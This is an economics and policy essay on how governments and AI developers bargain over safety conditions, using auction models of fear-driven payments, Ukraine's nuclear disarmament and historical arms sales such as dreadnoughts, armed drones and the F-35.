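A government's bargaining position can improve after it signs a deal. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and their host countries. A company considering a new mine can choose among countries, so it gets good terms. Once it has built the mine, it can't move it, so the host can demand more.

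A data centre could have the same effect. Before construction, the developer in the running example can leave for B at no cost, so A's limit is 3. If it then builds a data centre in A that would cost 4 to abandon, A's limit rises to 7. A sensible developer would expect this and might ask for legal guarantees or build in stages. Governments that ask for little at the start may still be able to ask for more later.

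The pattern doesn't hold equally well in every industry. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* analysed 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power explained how host countries treated the companies, but the shift in power towards the host was not inherent in manufacturing, although it seemed to be in mining and oil. A plausible reason is that a factory is less useful without new technology from its parent company.

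Data centres resemble both. The buildings and power lines stay where they are, as a mine does, but the host still needs new models and chips from abroad. Eden and Molot, in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, point out that a second wave of foreign firms turns the two-sided bargain into a three-sided one. A host with another developer waiting for its electricity can bargain harder with the one it already has.

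The host may also lack control of the data centre on its own soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, and concludes that building locally doesn't guarantee control when a foreign company runs the site. Washington can use American operators to regulate chips that are already abroad. The investment may therefore give the host leverage over the developer, but the American government may still have leverage over both.

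A government can also find it hard to switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The United States seems to have noticed this problem. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a June 2026 directive told its national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Supplier states can also drive customers away by using their power too freely. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) that a dominant state can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network.

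### Is safety always a cost to the developer?

These calculations assume that safety conditions cost the developer something. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits that assumption poorly because Anthropic wanted the restrictions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leaves open whether Anthropic refused out of conviction, for commercial positioning or to reach a compromise. If a reputation for refusing attracts customers, the added revenue offsets part of the restrictions' cost. A safety condition the developer would have adopted anyway has a cost of zero or less, so a rival can't win the developer over by waiving it.

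The dispute also shows that refusing a state can leave a developer worse off than simply having no deal. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic was the first American company to be labeled a supply-chain risk. In the formula, a penalty of 5 for refusing would raise the limit of a state with no rival from 10 to 15. The state can use that extra leverage to demand more safety or, as the Pentagon did, fewer restrictions.

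Competition can also make companies invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on a provider's AI model. Competition leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but it also lowers their own profits, which leaves them less to spend. Overall, competition can therefore raise or lower their safety spending.

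How much a safety condition burdens a company may depend on who else has to follow it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The companies take 18 months when they race, but the pace that would serve their joint interest is 69 months. The figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they aren't forecasts. But they show how a slowdown could badly hurt a company that slowed alone and still benefit all three if it bound them all.

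### What the existing models leave out

There is still little formal work on how governments bargain with AI developers. Lancieri and colleagues describe a game in which governments regulate and companies comply, evade the rules or withdraw, and in which companies play jurisdictions off against each other. The game classifies the possible outcomes but doesn't calculate how strict a government can be. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, offer a conceptual framework in which states and AI companies can strengthen as well as weaken each other.

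*The Great Game* comes closer, but it models bargaining between governments. It also assumes that neither great power can make its offer depend on whether the customer accepts the other's. This keeps the mathematics manageable but rules out explicitly exclusive deals, where a rival offer most weakens a state's leverage over a developer.

Leverage measures what a condition costs the developer, which may have little to do with how much it improves safety. A long delay, for example, might cost more than good security against theft and achieve less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that makes a general AI model, and specialist firms that adapt it. In that setting, a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialists can even make the final products less safe than no standard at all, because the general developer can spend less on safety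 and rely on the specialists to meet the standard. A state that has lost its leverage over a foreign developer may find this kind of rule the easiest to pass, since the specialists are often local firms that can't easily leave.

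## How can a seller make rival states pay out of fear?

A state that fears its rival tends to ask a developer for weaker safety conditions. A seller can also use that fear to collect money, sometimes from states that receive nothing. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out the most a seller could collect this way. The paper starts from the case of Ukraine, which inherited thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads and got substantial payments for giving them up.

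### Why refusing to take part doesn't protect a buyer

In the model, one seller has a single object to offer several potential buyers. Buyer i values it at π_i. If i buys it, each other buyer j suffers a harm α_ij, which can vary by pair. For example, a missile sale to an enemy might harm a country far more than a sale to a friendly neighbour. If nobody buys the object, value and harm are zero for every buyer.

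In Jehiel and colleagues' model, the seller first announces the rules of the sale and sticks to them. The buyers then decide simultaneously whether to take part. The seller can't take money from a buyer that refuses or force the object on it. But a buyer that refuses still suffers if a rival buys, whereas in ordinary auction theory it would lose nothing by staying away.

The seller exploits this by deciding in advance how to respond to each refusal. If a buyer refuses to take part, the seller gives the object to the rival that buyer fears most. Buyer i would then suffer its worst fear, f_i, which is the largest harm that any other buyer could do it by owning the object. To avoid that, it will pay up to f_i for a promise that nobody gets the object, or up to π_i + f_i for the object itself.

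If everyone knows all the valuations and harms, the seller can collect

R = Σ f_i + max{0, max_i (π_i − Σ_{j≠i} α_ij)}.

The first term adds up the worst harm that each buyer fears from a rival's purchase. For the second, the seller takes each buyer's valuation, subtracts the harm that its purchase would do to the others, and uses the largest result. If every result is negative, the seller keeps the object and the second term is zero.

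Suppose state A values a model at 5 and state B values it at 4. A loses 8 if B gets the model, and B loses 7 if A gets it. A sale to A is worth 5 − 7 = −2 to the two states together, and a sale to B is worth 4 − 8 = −4. The seller therefore sells to nobody and collects 8 from A and 7 from B, a total of 15.

Now suppose A would lose only 2 if B got the model, and B would lose only 1 if A got it. These harms add up to 3, and a sale to A has a net value of 5 − 1 = 4, so the seller can collect 7. A pays all of it and gets the model. B pays nothing, because A gets the model whether or not B pays.

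An ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays, raises less. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) analyses sealed-bid auctions with the same kinds of harm. With two buyers, each is willing to bid its valuation plus the harm it would avoid by winning, and the price is roughly the lower of the two buyers' totals.

| Harm to A if B buys | Harm to B if A buys | Ordinary auction | Seller that can threaten refusers |
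|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A buys for 4 | A buys for 5 |
| 2 | 1 | A buys for 5 | A buys for 7 |
| 8 | 7 | A buys for 11 | Nobody buys; A pays 8 and B pays 7 |

In the last row, A pays 11 in the ordinary auction for something worth 5 to it, because losing would leave it even worse off. A seller that can threaten states that refuse to pay earns 4 more than in the ordinary auction, without giving any state access. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, notes that under the seller's best scheme, each buyer ends up about as badly off as it would be in the outcome it fears most.

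States that don't want the model can also end up paying. Suppose the second example also has a state C. C has no use for the model, and nobody would mind if C had it. But C would lose 6 if B got the model and only 1 if A did. The seller still sells to A for 7, and it also collects 5 from C, which is what C gains from A buying the model instead of B.

Jehiel and colleagues call these outcomes efficient, meaning that they maximise the total value to the seller and the buyers. That total omits harm to everyone else, which matters for safety. The seller in the second example would still sell to A even if A's use of the model did 10 units of harm to countries outside the negotiation.

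### When buyers keep secrets

In practice, a seller wouldn't know how much each state values the model or how much harm that state would do with it. Jehiel and colleagues work through an example with two buyers, each of which knows only its own valuation and the harm it would do to the other. Both numbers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

To get a buyer to reveal a high valuation, the seller has to leave it some profit. In this example, that lowers the seller's gain from selling to a buyer with valuation v from v to 2v − 1. A sale also lowers the other buyer's payment for protection by 1/2, the average harm. The seller therefore sells only if 2v − 1 − 1/2 is at least zero, which requires a valuation of at least 3/4.

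A buyer with a valuation below 3/4 has no chance of getting the object, but it still pays 3/8. If it refused to take part, the other buyer would get the object, and the buyer that refused would lose 1/2 on average. If it takes part, the other buyer gets the object only when that buyer's valuation is above 3/4, which happens a quarter of the time. Taking part therefore reduces the expected loss to 1/8, and the buyer will pay the difference of 3/8.

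The seller's expected revenue is 107/96, or about 1.11. Without the harms, the best auction would have a reserve price of 1/2 and bring in 5/12, or about 0.42. Fear makes the seller's revenue nearly three times as large, even though the chance of a sale falls from 75 per cent to about 44 per cent. Each buyer pays at least 3/8, and these minimum payments make up two-thirds of the revenue.

Secrecy also makes the outcome more dangerous. The harm a buyer would do to others doesn't affect what it is willing to pay, so the seller can't use prices to discover that harm. A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 can win even if it would do a harm of 1. A state's high bid is therefore poor evidence that the state is safe to supply, and a developer would need another check, such as monitoring how the state uses the model.

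A seller that can charge only the winner may be more willing to sell. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005), a survey of this research, reports that such a seller may do best to set a reserve price below its own value for the object. The lower reserve makes a sale more likely, and buyers bid higher for fear that a rival will win. Whether fear leads a developer to hold a model back or to sell it more freely could therefore depend on whether it can charge states that it doesn't supply.

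### What Ukraine received for its warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles and about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Jehiel and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping them would have cost more than $5 billion a year. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) reports that officers of the rocket forces told Ukrainian officials soon after independence that the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and that the infrastructure to maintain them would cost billions. The government didn't mention this review in public, perhaps because this would have weakened its bargaining position.

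In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send all the strategic warheads to Russia in exchange for nuclear power station fuel equal in value to the uranium in the warheads. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling the missiles and silos, and advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel shipments. Russia also agreed to write off $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt to pay for the uranium in the smaller, tactical warheads it had removed earlier. By March the Americans planned to give Ukraine $700 million in aid, half of it for dismantling weapons, and in November President Clinton announced another $200 million. Jehiel and colleagues put the cancelled debt higher, at around $900 million, and report that Ukraine was asking for $3 billion to complete disarmament.

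They compare this to the case where the seller sells to nobody. Neither Russia nor the United States needed Ukraine's old weapons, but both feared that the weapons would spread, perhaps to the Middle East. Both paid Ukraine to make sure that the weapons didn't spread.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, says Washington mainly wanted to prevent the Soviet collapse from creating new nuclear states. The fear was mostly that Ukraine itself would keep the weapons, which could influence Washington even without a second bidder. Much of the money also had an ordinary explanation, since the uranium was commercially valuable and somebody had to pay for destroying the silos.

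The buyers also made threats. When Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had second thoughts two days before the signing, Clinton warned him that backing out could seriously damage relations with the United States. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, the historian Mariana Budjeryn argues that Ukraine failed to change the terms of its disarmament. In her view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons, was too comprehensive for a new state to challenge under heavy diplomatic pressure.

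Still, fear seems to have raised the price. Pifer thinks Washington's early fixation on the warheads may have made some Ukrainians see them as a more valuable bargaining chip. A government could make the same mistake with a developer by publicly saying how much it fears a rival getting a model.

The security promises Ukraine received for giving up its nuclear weapons were the part of the deal it needed most, and they proved the least reliable. Ukraine had wanted guarantees. Pifer (2019), in *Ukraine, nuclear weapons and the trilateral statement 25 years later*, recalls that Washington wouldn't make a military commitment of the kind NATO allies have, so Ukraine accepted "assurances" instead. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

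Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and the war has now lasted almost five years. Leonid Kuchma, who signed the Budapest Memorandum as Ukraine's president, told Averre (2026) in an interview for *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* that any new security arrangement must set out exactly who does what, and under what circumstances. On the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, Clinton wrote that Ukraine had kept its commitments and could expect the other signatories to keep theirs (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026).

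It's hard to know whether keeping some weapons would have prevented the invasion. Pifer accepts that it might have, but thinks Ukraine would then have received little Western aid and faced Russia alone in a crisis.

Ukraine handed over warheads as it received fuel, with at least 200 warheads and 100 tons of uranium due in the first ten months, so either side could stop if the other did. Ukraine had no similar way to enforce the promise about its borders once the warheads were gone. A developer that gives up a sale in return for future legal favours would take much the same risk.

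Governments can also reward restraint by changing the law. Jehiel and colleagues mention that China agreed not to sell its M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries, and in return the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China. A government could similarly offer a developer quicker permits for delaying a release or withholding a model from certain customers. However, a dismantled warhead is permanently gone, whereas a developer can return the next year with a more frightening model and ask for more.

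### When a state should stay out of the bidding

If the seller runs an ordinary auction and doesn't punish refusers, a frightened state can sometimes do better by staying away. Suppose A, B and C each value exclusive use of a model at 4, and would suffer these harms if another state won:

| Winner | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 1 |
| B | 8 | – | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | – |

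If all three bid, A and B drive the price up to 11. A wins and ends up 7 worse off than if nobody had bought. If A stays out, B has much less to fear and bids only about 5. C outbids B, and A loses only 3.

A bidder that is likely to lose can also have reason to withdraw. If it stays, a rival may outbid everyone for fear that it will win, whereas without it the prize would go to someone it finds less threatening. Jehiel and Moldovanu think this explains a 1992 takeover battle for the mineral water company Perrier. The French food group BSN feared that Italy's Agnelli group would win, so it sold its own Perrier shares to Nestlé and backed Nestlé's bid.

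Allies may also stay out of the bidding to let someone else pay. Suppose two allies have no use for a model, but each would lose 10 if a hostile state got it, and the hostile state values it at 3. Either ally could outbid the hostile state by paying about 3, but each would prefer that the other did. If both wait too long, the hostile state gets the model.

Staying out works only if the other bidders believe it. In the example with A, B and C, if A turned up and bid zero, B would still expect it to come back with a higher bid. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest ways to make withdrawal credible, such as missing the deadline for a deposit or spending the budget on something else. Spending the budget would be hard for a large government to make convincing, because it can usually find more money. Staying out is also a bad idea if the seller can carry out the threat in the 1996 model. If A refused to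 take part, the seller would give the AI model to B, and A would lose 8.

The bidders' beliefs about each other matter much more here than in an ordinary auction. Suppose again that each of three states values the model at 4. Two of them are enemies, and each would lose 8 if the other won but only 2 if the third state did. The third state would lose 5 if either enemy won. If the enemies each expect the other to win, they bid against each other and the price reaches about 12. If they both expect the third state to win, it wins at about 6. A seller could therefore double its revenue just by persuading each enemy that the other will win unless it is outbid.

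### How well does this fit AI?

The 1996 model has one object and one buyer, while a developer can sell access to many states at once, but that doesn't necessarily make fear less profitable. In the first example, A and B value access at 5 and 4, and fear losing 8 and 7 if the other gets it. If both get access and each still does the other the same harm, they are 6 worse off in total than if neither has it. The developer still does best to supply neither and collect 15.

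But a model may also protect its owner. If A can use it to find and fix the flaws that B would attack, having its own copy removes some of the harm. Suppose a copy removes all of the harm. If we extend the same reasoning to two copies, A would pay 5 for the model and another 8 to avoid being the only state without it, while B would pay 4 and another 7. The developer supplies both states and collects 24. If a copy removes the same share of the harm for each state, the developer prefers supplying both to supplying neither once that share exceeds 40 per cent.

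This resembles Jack Clark's description of OpenAI's 2017 plan, under which refusing to fund the company would have been dangerous. The threat is also easier to believe in this version because the developer wants to supply B anyway.

Exclusivity is harder to sell when copies are unlimited. The 2005 survey describes two companies that keep out a newcomer by each buying one of the two licences on sale. States can't buy up every copy of a model, so they would have to rely on the developer's promise not to sell to their rivals. That promise is also worth less if other developers soon catch up, as Anthropic expected with Mythos, because A is then paying only to delay its rival's access for a short time.

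#### Would the developer carry out its threat?

In the first example, the developer collects 15 if both states take part. If A refuses, the developer is supposed to sell to B, which will pay only 4. The developer would rather reopen talks with A, which would pay up to 8 to stop the sale. If A expects this, it can refuse the first demand and wait for a lower one. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that the seller's power depends on threats it may not want to carry out.

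A state's power to set safety conditions also depends on whether the developer can commit to its price. In the second example, A pays 7 for the model. A developer that could commit to that price would reject any safety condition that lowered its return, so A would have to pay extra for testing. A developer that can't commit could get only 4 from B if A walked away, so A could impose conditions costing the developer up to 3. Repeated dealing might help a developer build a reputation for carrying out threats, but with only a few states as customers, each punishment would be expensive.

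Selling weights makes commitment even harder. Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey describes a model in which each owner can resell the object until a deadline, and nobody can commit to future behaviour. The final owner is then the same regardless of who owned the object first. The problem is probably worse with weights, because a buyer can pass on a copy and keep its own. A state that pays to stop a direct sale to its rival may gain little if the rival can buy a copy from another customer.

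#### What a ban does to the price of fear

Unlike the buyers in the model, a home state can forbid the sale. Suppose A is the home state in the first example and bans both sales to B and payments from B. A then has nothing to fear from refusing to pay, so instead of paying 8 without getting the AI model, it gets the AI model for at most 5, its own valuation.

The ban has to cover payments as well as sales. If B can't buy the model but can still pay the developer, it will pay up to 7 to keep the model from A. The ban also has to work, because if A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B will get the model anyway after A refuses, A's worst fear goes back up to 2.

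B can't forbid a sale to A, so the cost of fear is likely to fall mostly on foreign states.

#### Could the buyers refuse together?

In the first example, A and B would save 15 between them if both refused to deal with the developer. Jehiel and colleagues find that this kind of agreement doesn't hold if the buyers can't pay each other. Once B has promised to stay out, the developer can offer A the model for 2. A gains 3 by accepting, and B loses 7.

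The buyers can do better by paying each other. B could give A 6 to stay out, which is more than A could gain by buying the model and less than B would lose if A bought it. Jehiel and colleagues show that, whatever scheme the seller uses, the buyers can find an agreement with such payments that leaves them better off, unless one buyer values the object far more than everything else at stake. But a seller that knows what the buyers have agreed can design a scheme that tempts some of them to break the agreement.

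*Strategic Nonparticipation* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about deals that anyone can leave. If B is paying A 6 to stay out, B could save money by paying the developer 5 not to sell. If both states are paying the developer not to sell, they could save money by agreeing with each other not to buy, which brings back the original temptation. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that no agreement is stable unless one buyer's valuation is very high compared with the harms and the other valuations. Among other conditions, that valuation must be at least twice the total harm that the buyer's purchase would do to the others. In the first example, A's valuation would have to be at least 14, but it is 5.

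These results assume that no outside authority enforces the deal. A treaty with inspections and penalties could change them, though states would still have to agree on who pays whom. Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey reports that when buyers keep their valuations secret, a group of them may fail to share information efficiently even if they can pay each other. Two rival governments would have the same problem, since B can pay A less by pretending to be less afraid, and A can get more from B by pretending to want the model more.

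## What happened when arms buyers and sellers had rivals to turn to?

Governments have sold weapons to one another, and argued over the terms, for well over a century, so the arms trade gives some evidence of whether a supplier's conditions survive when the buyer can buy elsewhere. In a few cases, sellers also profited from their buyers' fear of each other, much as auction theory predicts.

### Submarines and battleships for rival navies

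Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish arms maker based in London, sold some of the first military submarines in the 1880s. One of his agents, Basil Zaharoff, later became notorious for arming both sides of conflicts. In the popular story, Zaharoff sold a submarine to Greece, used that sale to frighten the Ottoman Empire into buying two, and then used those sales to frighten Russia into buying two more.

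The record supports only part of this. Greece did buy Nordenfelt's first submarine in 1886, and the Ottomans soon bought two. Russia agreed to take a larger one, but it ran aground off Denmark during delivery in 1888, and Russia refused to pay. Accounts of what Zaharoff told each government in private come mostly from popular biographies, so it's hard to know how much his warnings mattered. The Ottomans might have wanted submarines as soon as a neighbour had one, whoever was selling.

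The submarines were also poor weapons. The Ottoman Abdül Hamid was the first submarine in the world to fire a torpedo underwater, but it made only about four knots submerged and was dangerously unstable. A government hurrying to match a rival may not test its purchase carefully. Russia fared best because it hadn't paid before delivery.

A much more expensive race began in South America two decades later, over dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that far outclassed older ones. Brazil ordered three, and Argentina and Chile responded by ordering two each. The British shipbuilder Armstrong Whitworth started building Brazil's third ship in September 1911 and Chile's first that November. Each country's order gave its neighbours a reason to place the next one, so the company didn't need to hold an auction.

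Argentina had rival sellers to choose from, though. Its naval commission invited bids from shipyards in several countries, combined the best features of their designs, and asked them to bid again on the improved version. British shipbuilders complained that Argentina was giving away their trade secrets. American yards won the order after the US government lobbied for them and reportedly agreed to share naval technology it normally kept secret. If so, competition among suppliers weakened a security restriction even though Argentina and the United States were on good terms.

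By 1913 Brazil no longer wanted its third dreadnought and put the unfinished ship up for sale. Italy was interested, so France, its naval rival, backed a Greek bid to stop Italy from getting it. The Ottomans, who feared a Greek dreadnought, bought the ship in December. Greece then bought two older battleships from the United States. France helped the bidder it feared less, much as BSN later did in the Perrier takeover.

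### Britain keeps two Ottoman battleships

In the summer of 1914, British yards were finishing two battleships for the Ottoman navy, one of them the former Brazilian ship. The Ottomans had paid for them partly with public donations. Britain seized one on 31 July and the other within days, although the Ottoman Empire was neutral and Britain had not yet entered the First World War.

Britain later offered to pay for the use of the ships it had seized, and to return them after the war if the Ottomans stayed neutral. Germany could offer ships immediately, because two of its warships had escaped to Ottoman waters in August. It transferred them to the Ottoman navy with their German crews. On 29 October these ships attacked Russian ports under their German admiral, which brought the Ottomans into the war. Britain's seizure caused great anger, but it probably didn't decide which side the empire joined.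 Ottoman leaders were already negotiating a secret alliance with Germany, which they signed on 2 August.

Britain treated Chile more gently. It bought Chile's unfinished battleship in September 1914 and sold it back in 1920. Chile was friendly and had no other supplier ready to provide a replacement, so it had little reason to turn against Britain.

In both cases Britain could keep the ships because they were still in British yards. It could not have recalled them from Constantinople or Valparaíso. A home state has a similar advantage with an AI model that runs on servers within its borders.

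### Egypt and Jordan look to Moscow

Egypt shows how a buyer with a second supplier can escape conditions altogether. The United States, Britain and France had agreed in 1950 to ration arms sales to the Middle East. After an Israeli raid on Gaza in February 1955, Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted more weapons than they would sell him. Washington would sell him some but wanted payment in dollars, which Egypt lacked. The alternative was American military aid, which came with advisers and restrictions on how Egypt could use the weapons.

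Nasser told American officials that he could get arms from Moscow, and some suspected he was bluffing. In September he announced a deal with Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union. Egypt got jet fighters, bombers and tanks, paid largely in cotton, and accepted none of the American conditions. The deal also ended the three powers' control of the region's arms supply, and France was soon selling Israel advanced jets.

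Turning to the Soviet Union in 1955 freed Egypt from Washington's conditions, but Moscow gained leverage of its own once Egypt relied on Soviet equipment. In the 1970s Egypt quarrelled with Moscow and ran short of spare parts for its Soviet aircraft, which helped push it towards the United States.

Jordan tried something similar twenty years later and got a different result. In 1975 King Hussein asked the United States for 14 batteries of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. Members of Congress feared that Jordan might move the missiles forward to cover an attack on Israel. President Ford withdrew the proposal, then won Congress over by promising that Jordan would install the missiles permanently at fixed sites. Hussein found the condition insulting. When a dispute over the cost held up the deal in 1976, he visited Moscow and discussed buying Soviet air defences instead.

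The United States then persuaded Saudi Arabia to pay more, roughly half a billion dollars, and Jordan took the American missiles, which still had to stay at fixed sites. Jordan's Soviet option seems to have improved the financial terms without weakening the safety condition. This fits the bargaining calculation fairly well, since a supplier that improves its offer can keep a stricter condition.

Hussein's alternative was also worth less to him than Nasser's had been. Jordan's forces mostly used American and British equipment, and Jordan relied on American aid. Soviet missiles would have required new training and a new source of spare parts. Saudi Arabia, which was paying, didn't want Soviet advisers in Jordan.

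The condition that Jordan keep its American anti-aircraft missiles in fixed positions became less effective over time. In the early 1980s Washington still refused to sell Jordan mobile ones, so Jordan bought some from the Soviet Union while leaving the American missiles in place.

### Armed drones

The United States faced a similar problem with armed drones, though it began by refusing to sell them to many countries. In 1987 it had helped set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement among supplier states to limit the spread of missiles. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports in the strictest category, which covers systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The rule was meant for missiles, but it also covered large American drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper.

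The United States sold armed Reaper drones to a few close allies and turned down others, including Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. China, which isn't a member of the regime, sold armed drones to both, and to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. An American sale would have required the buyer to promise to obey the laws of war and accept monitoring of how it used the aircraft. The Emirates later used Chinese drones in Libya's civil war, despite a United Nations arms embargo.

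The Chinese drones weren't as good. An American inspector general reported in 2019 that Iraq could fully operate only one of its more than ten, because of maintenance problems. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale the same year. But a mediocre drone can hit a target that has no air defences, so the Chinese drones were a good enough substitute for much of what these governments wanted to do.

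The United States gradually relaxed its policy. In 2018 it let American companies sell armed drones directly to foreign governments, and in 2020 it stopped applying the strictest treatment to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. In September 2025 the State Department decided to review sales of large drones as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft. The United States no longer refuses sales almost automatically, but buyers can still face case-by-case review and restrictions on use.

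Chinese competition was a major argument for these changes, though American manufacturers also wanted the business. There was also a safety argument that if a buyer can get an armed drone from China, refusing to sell it an American one mainly gives up the chance to monitor its use. This is reasonable, but it depends on the buyer wanting the American product enough to accept monitoring. It would be a poor reason to supply a country that couldn't get anything similar elsewhere.

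China still competes for the same customers. Breaking Defense's *F-35, tank sales part of new US-Saudi strategic defense agreement* (2025) reports that at the 2025 Dubai Airshow, China displayed its Wing Loong X as a competitor to the Reaper, and Russia pitched its Su-57 fighter as an alternative to the American F-35.

### The F-35 and its conditions

Few countries make a stealth fighter comparable to the F-35, which also needs a steady supply of American parts, software and maintenance. The United States should therefore be able to impose strict conditions on buyers. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have all tested this, with different results.

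#### Turkey

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 jets. Its companies made more than 900 components and did about six or seven per cent of the industrial work, as Newdick (2026) recounts in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*. Turkey also wanted a long-range air defence system, but it failed to agree terms for the American Patriot and bought the Russian S-400 instead.

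Turkey accepted its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas in 2018, but its jets never left the United States. American officials feared that a Russian S-400 air-defence system operating near F-35s could collect information on how to detect them. When Turkey took delivery of the S-400 in 2019, Washington removed the country from the F-35 programme. Congress then passed a law forbidding any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400.

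The condition has held for seven years, though it has harmed both countries. The Pentagon had to find other manufacturers for Turkey's components, and Turkey lost its planned fleet and billions of dollars in expected work. Turkey has since agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons, sought new F-16s from the United States, and worked on its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. But Newdick notes that the Kaan faces serious development and engine-supply problems, and the F-35 is still very attractive to the Turkish air force.

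Turkey may now comply. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said it had agreed to "get rid of" its S-400s and would get F-35s. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the United States would first have to verify that the missiles were gone. Turkey hasn't announced who will take the missiles, and the State Department says its position on Turkey's eligibility is unchanged. The Turkish defence minister wants the original order of 100 jets on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*.

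Whether the condition worked depends on what Washington wanted. It protected the F-35's secrets from the start, because Turkey never took the jets home. But as a way to keep a NATO ally from buying Russian air defences, the threat failed in 2019 and may be succeeding only now.

#### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates came close to buying the F-35. In late 2020 the US government told Congress it planned to sell them up to fifty for $10.4 billion, as DefenceTalk reported in *UAE to Buy 50 F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. In January 2021 the two governments finalised letters of agreement for a wider package worth about $23 billion, which the UAE Embassy describes in *The UAE and the F-35*. The State Department confirmed in April that the sales would proceed.

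Washington also wanted assurances about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in Emirati telephone networks and about the country's military ties with China. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how they could operate the jets, and the cost. The same month they ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

The Rafale isn't a stealth aircraft, but it was good enough to let the Emirates walk away from the F-35. They kept talking to both China and the United States, sending defence officials to Beijing and Washington within weeks of each other in April 2024 (Gosselin-Malo, *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*, 2024). In October 2026 they deepened their ties with France through a deal on a newer version of the Rafale (Rahman and Rose, *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal*,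 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Says US Will Sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia* attributes the failure to sell F-35s to the Emirates to their ties with China. The United States kept its condition, but the Emirates didn't change their policy as Washington wanted.

#### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has done better. In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of 48 F-35s to it for $24.3 billion. The Biden administration had explored supplying the jets as part of a broader agreement requiring Saudi Arabia to establish normal relations with Israel, according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Trump administration went ahead without that condition, although Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025) reported that Israel, the only Middle Eastern country that flies the F-35,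 had asked Trump to keep it.

It's less clear what will happen to the security conditions. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency examined whether China could learn the F-35's secrets by spying in Saudi Arabia or through its military ties there. The agency recommended allowing only American and Saudi personnel into places that house the jet's sensitive technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials warn China could acquire F-35 tech through Saudi Arabia*. Its analysts doubted that the kingdom would agree to limit its contacts with the Chinese military or remove Chinese telecommunications equipment.

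Congress may still resist the sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia. When the State Department approved it, the sale still faced formal notification and a 30-day review, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Congress could vote to block it, but the president could veto that, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

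### When do conditions survive?

Conditions seem to last longer when the buyer can't find a close substitute and will need the seller's help for years. The table shows how well this fits cases where a government set a condition on a sale and the buyer had some alternative.

| Case | Buyer's alternative | Need for continuing support | What happened to the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1955 | Soviet weapons on easy terms | High, but Moscow could provide it | Egypt escaped it |
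| Jordan, 1976 | Soviet missiles that fitted poorly with its other equipment | High | Jordan accepted it |
| Armed drones | Cheaper Chinese models, good enough for many uses | Moderate | The US relaxed it |
| Turkey's F-35s | Less advanced fighters | High | Turkey lost the jets and now offers to comply |
| Emirati F-35s | French Rafales | High | The US kept it and made no sale |
| Saudi F-35s | Less advanced fighters | High | The US dropped the link to Israel |

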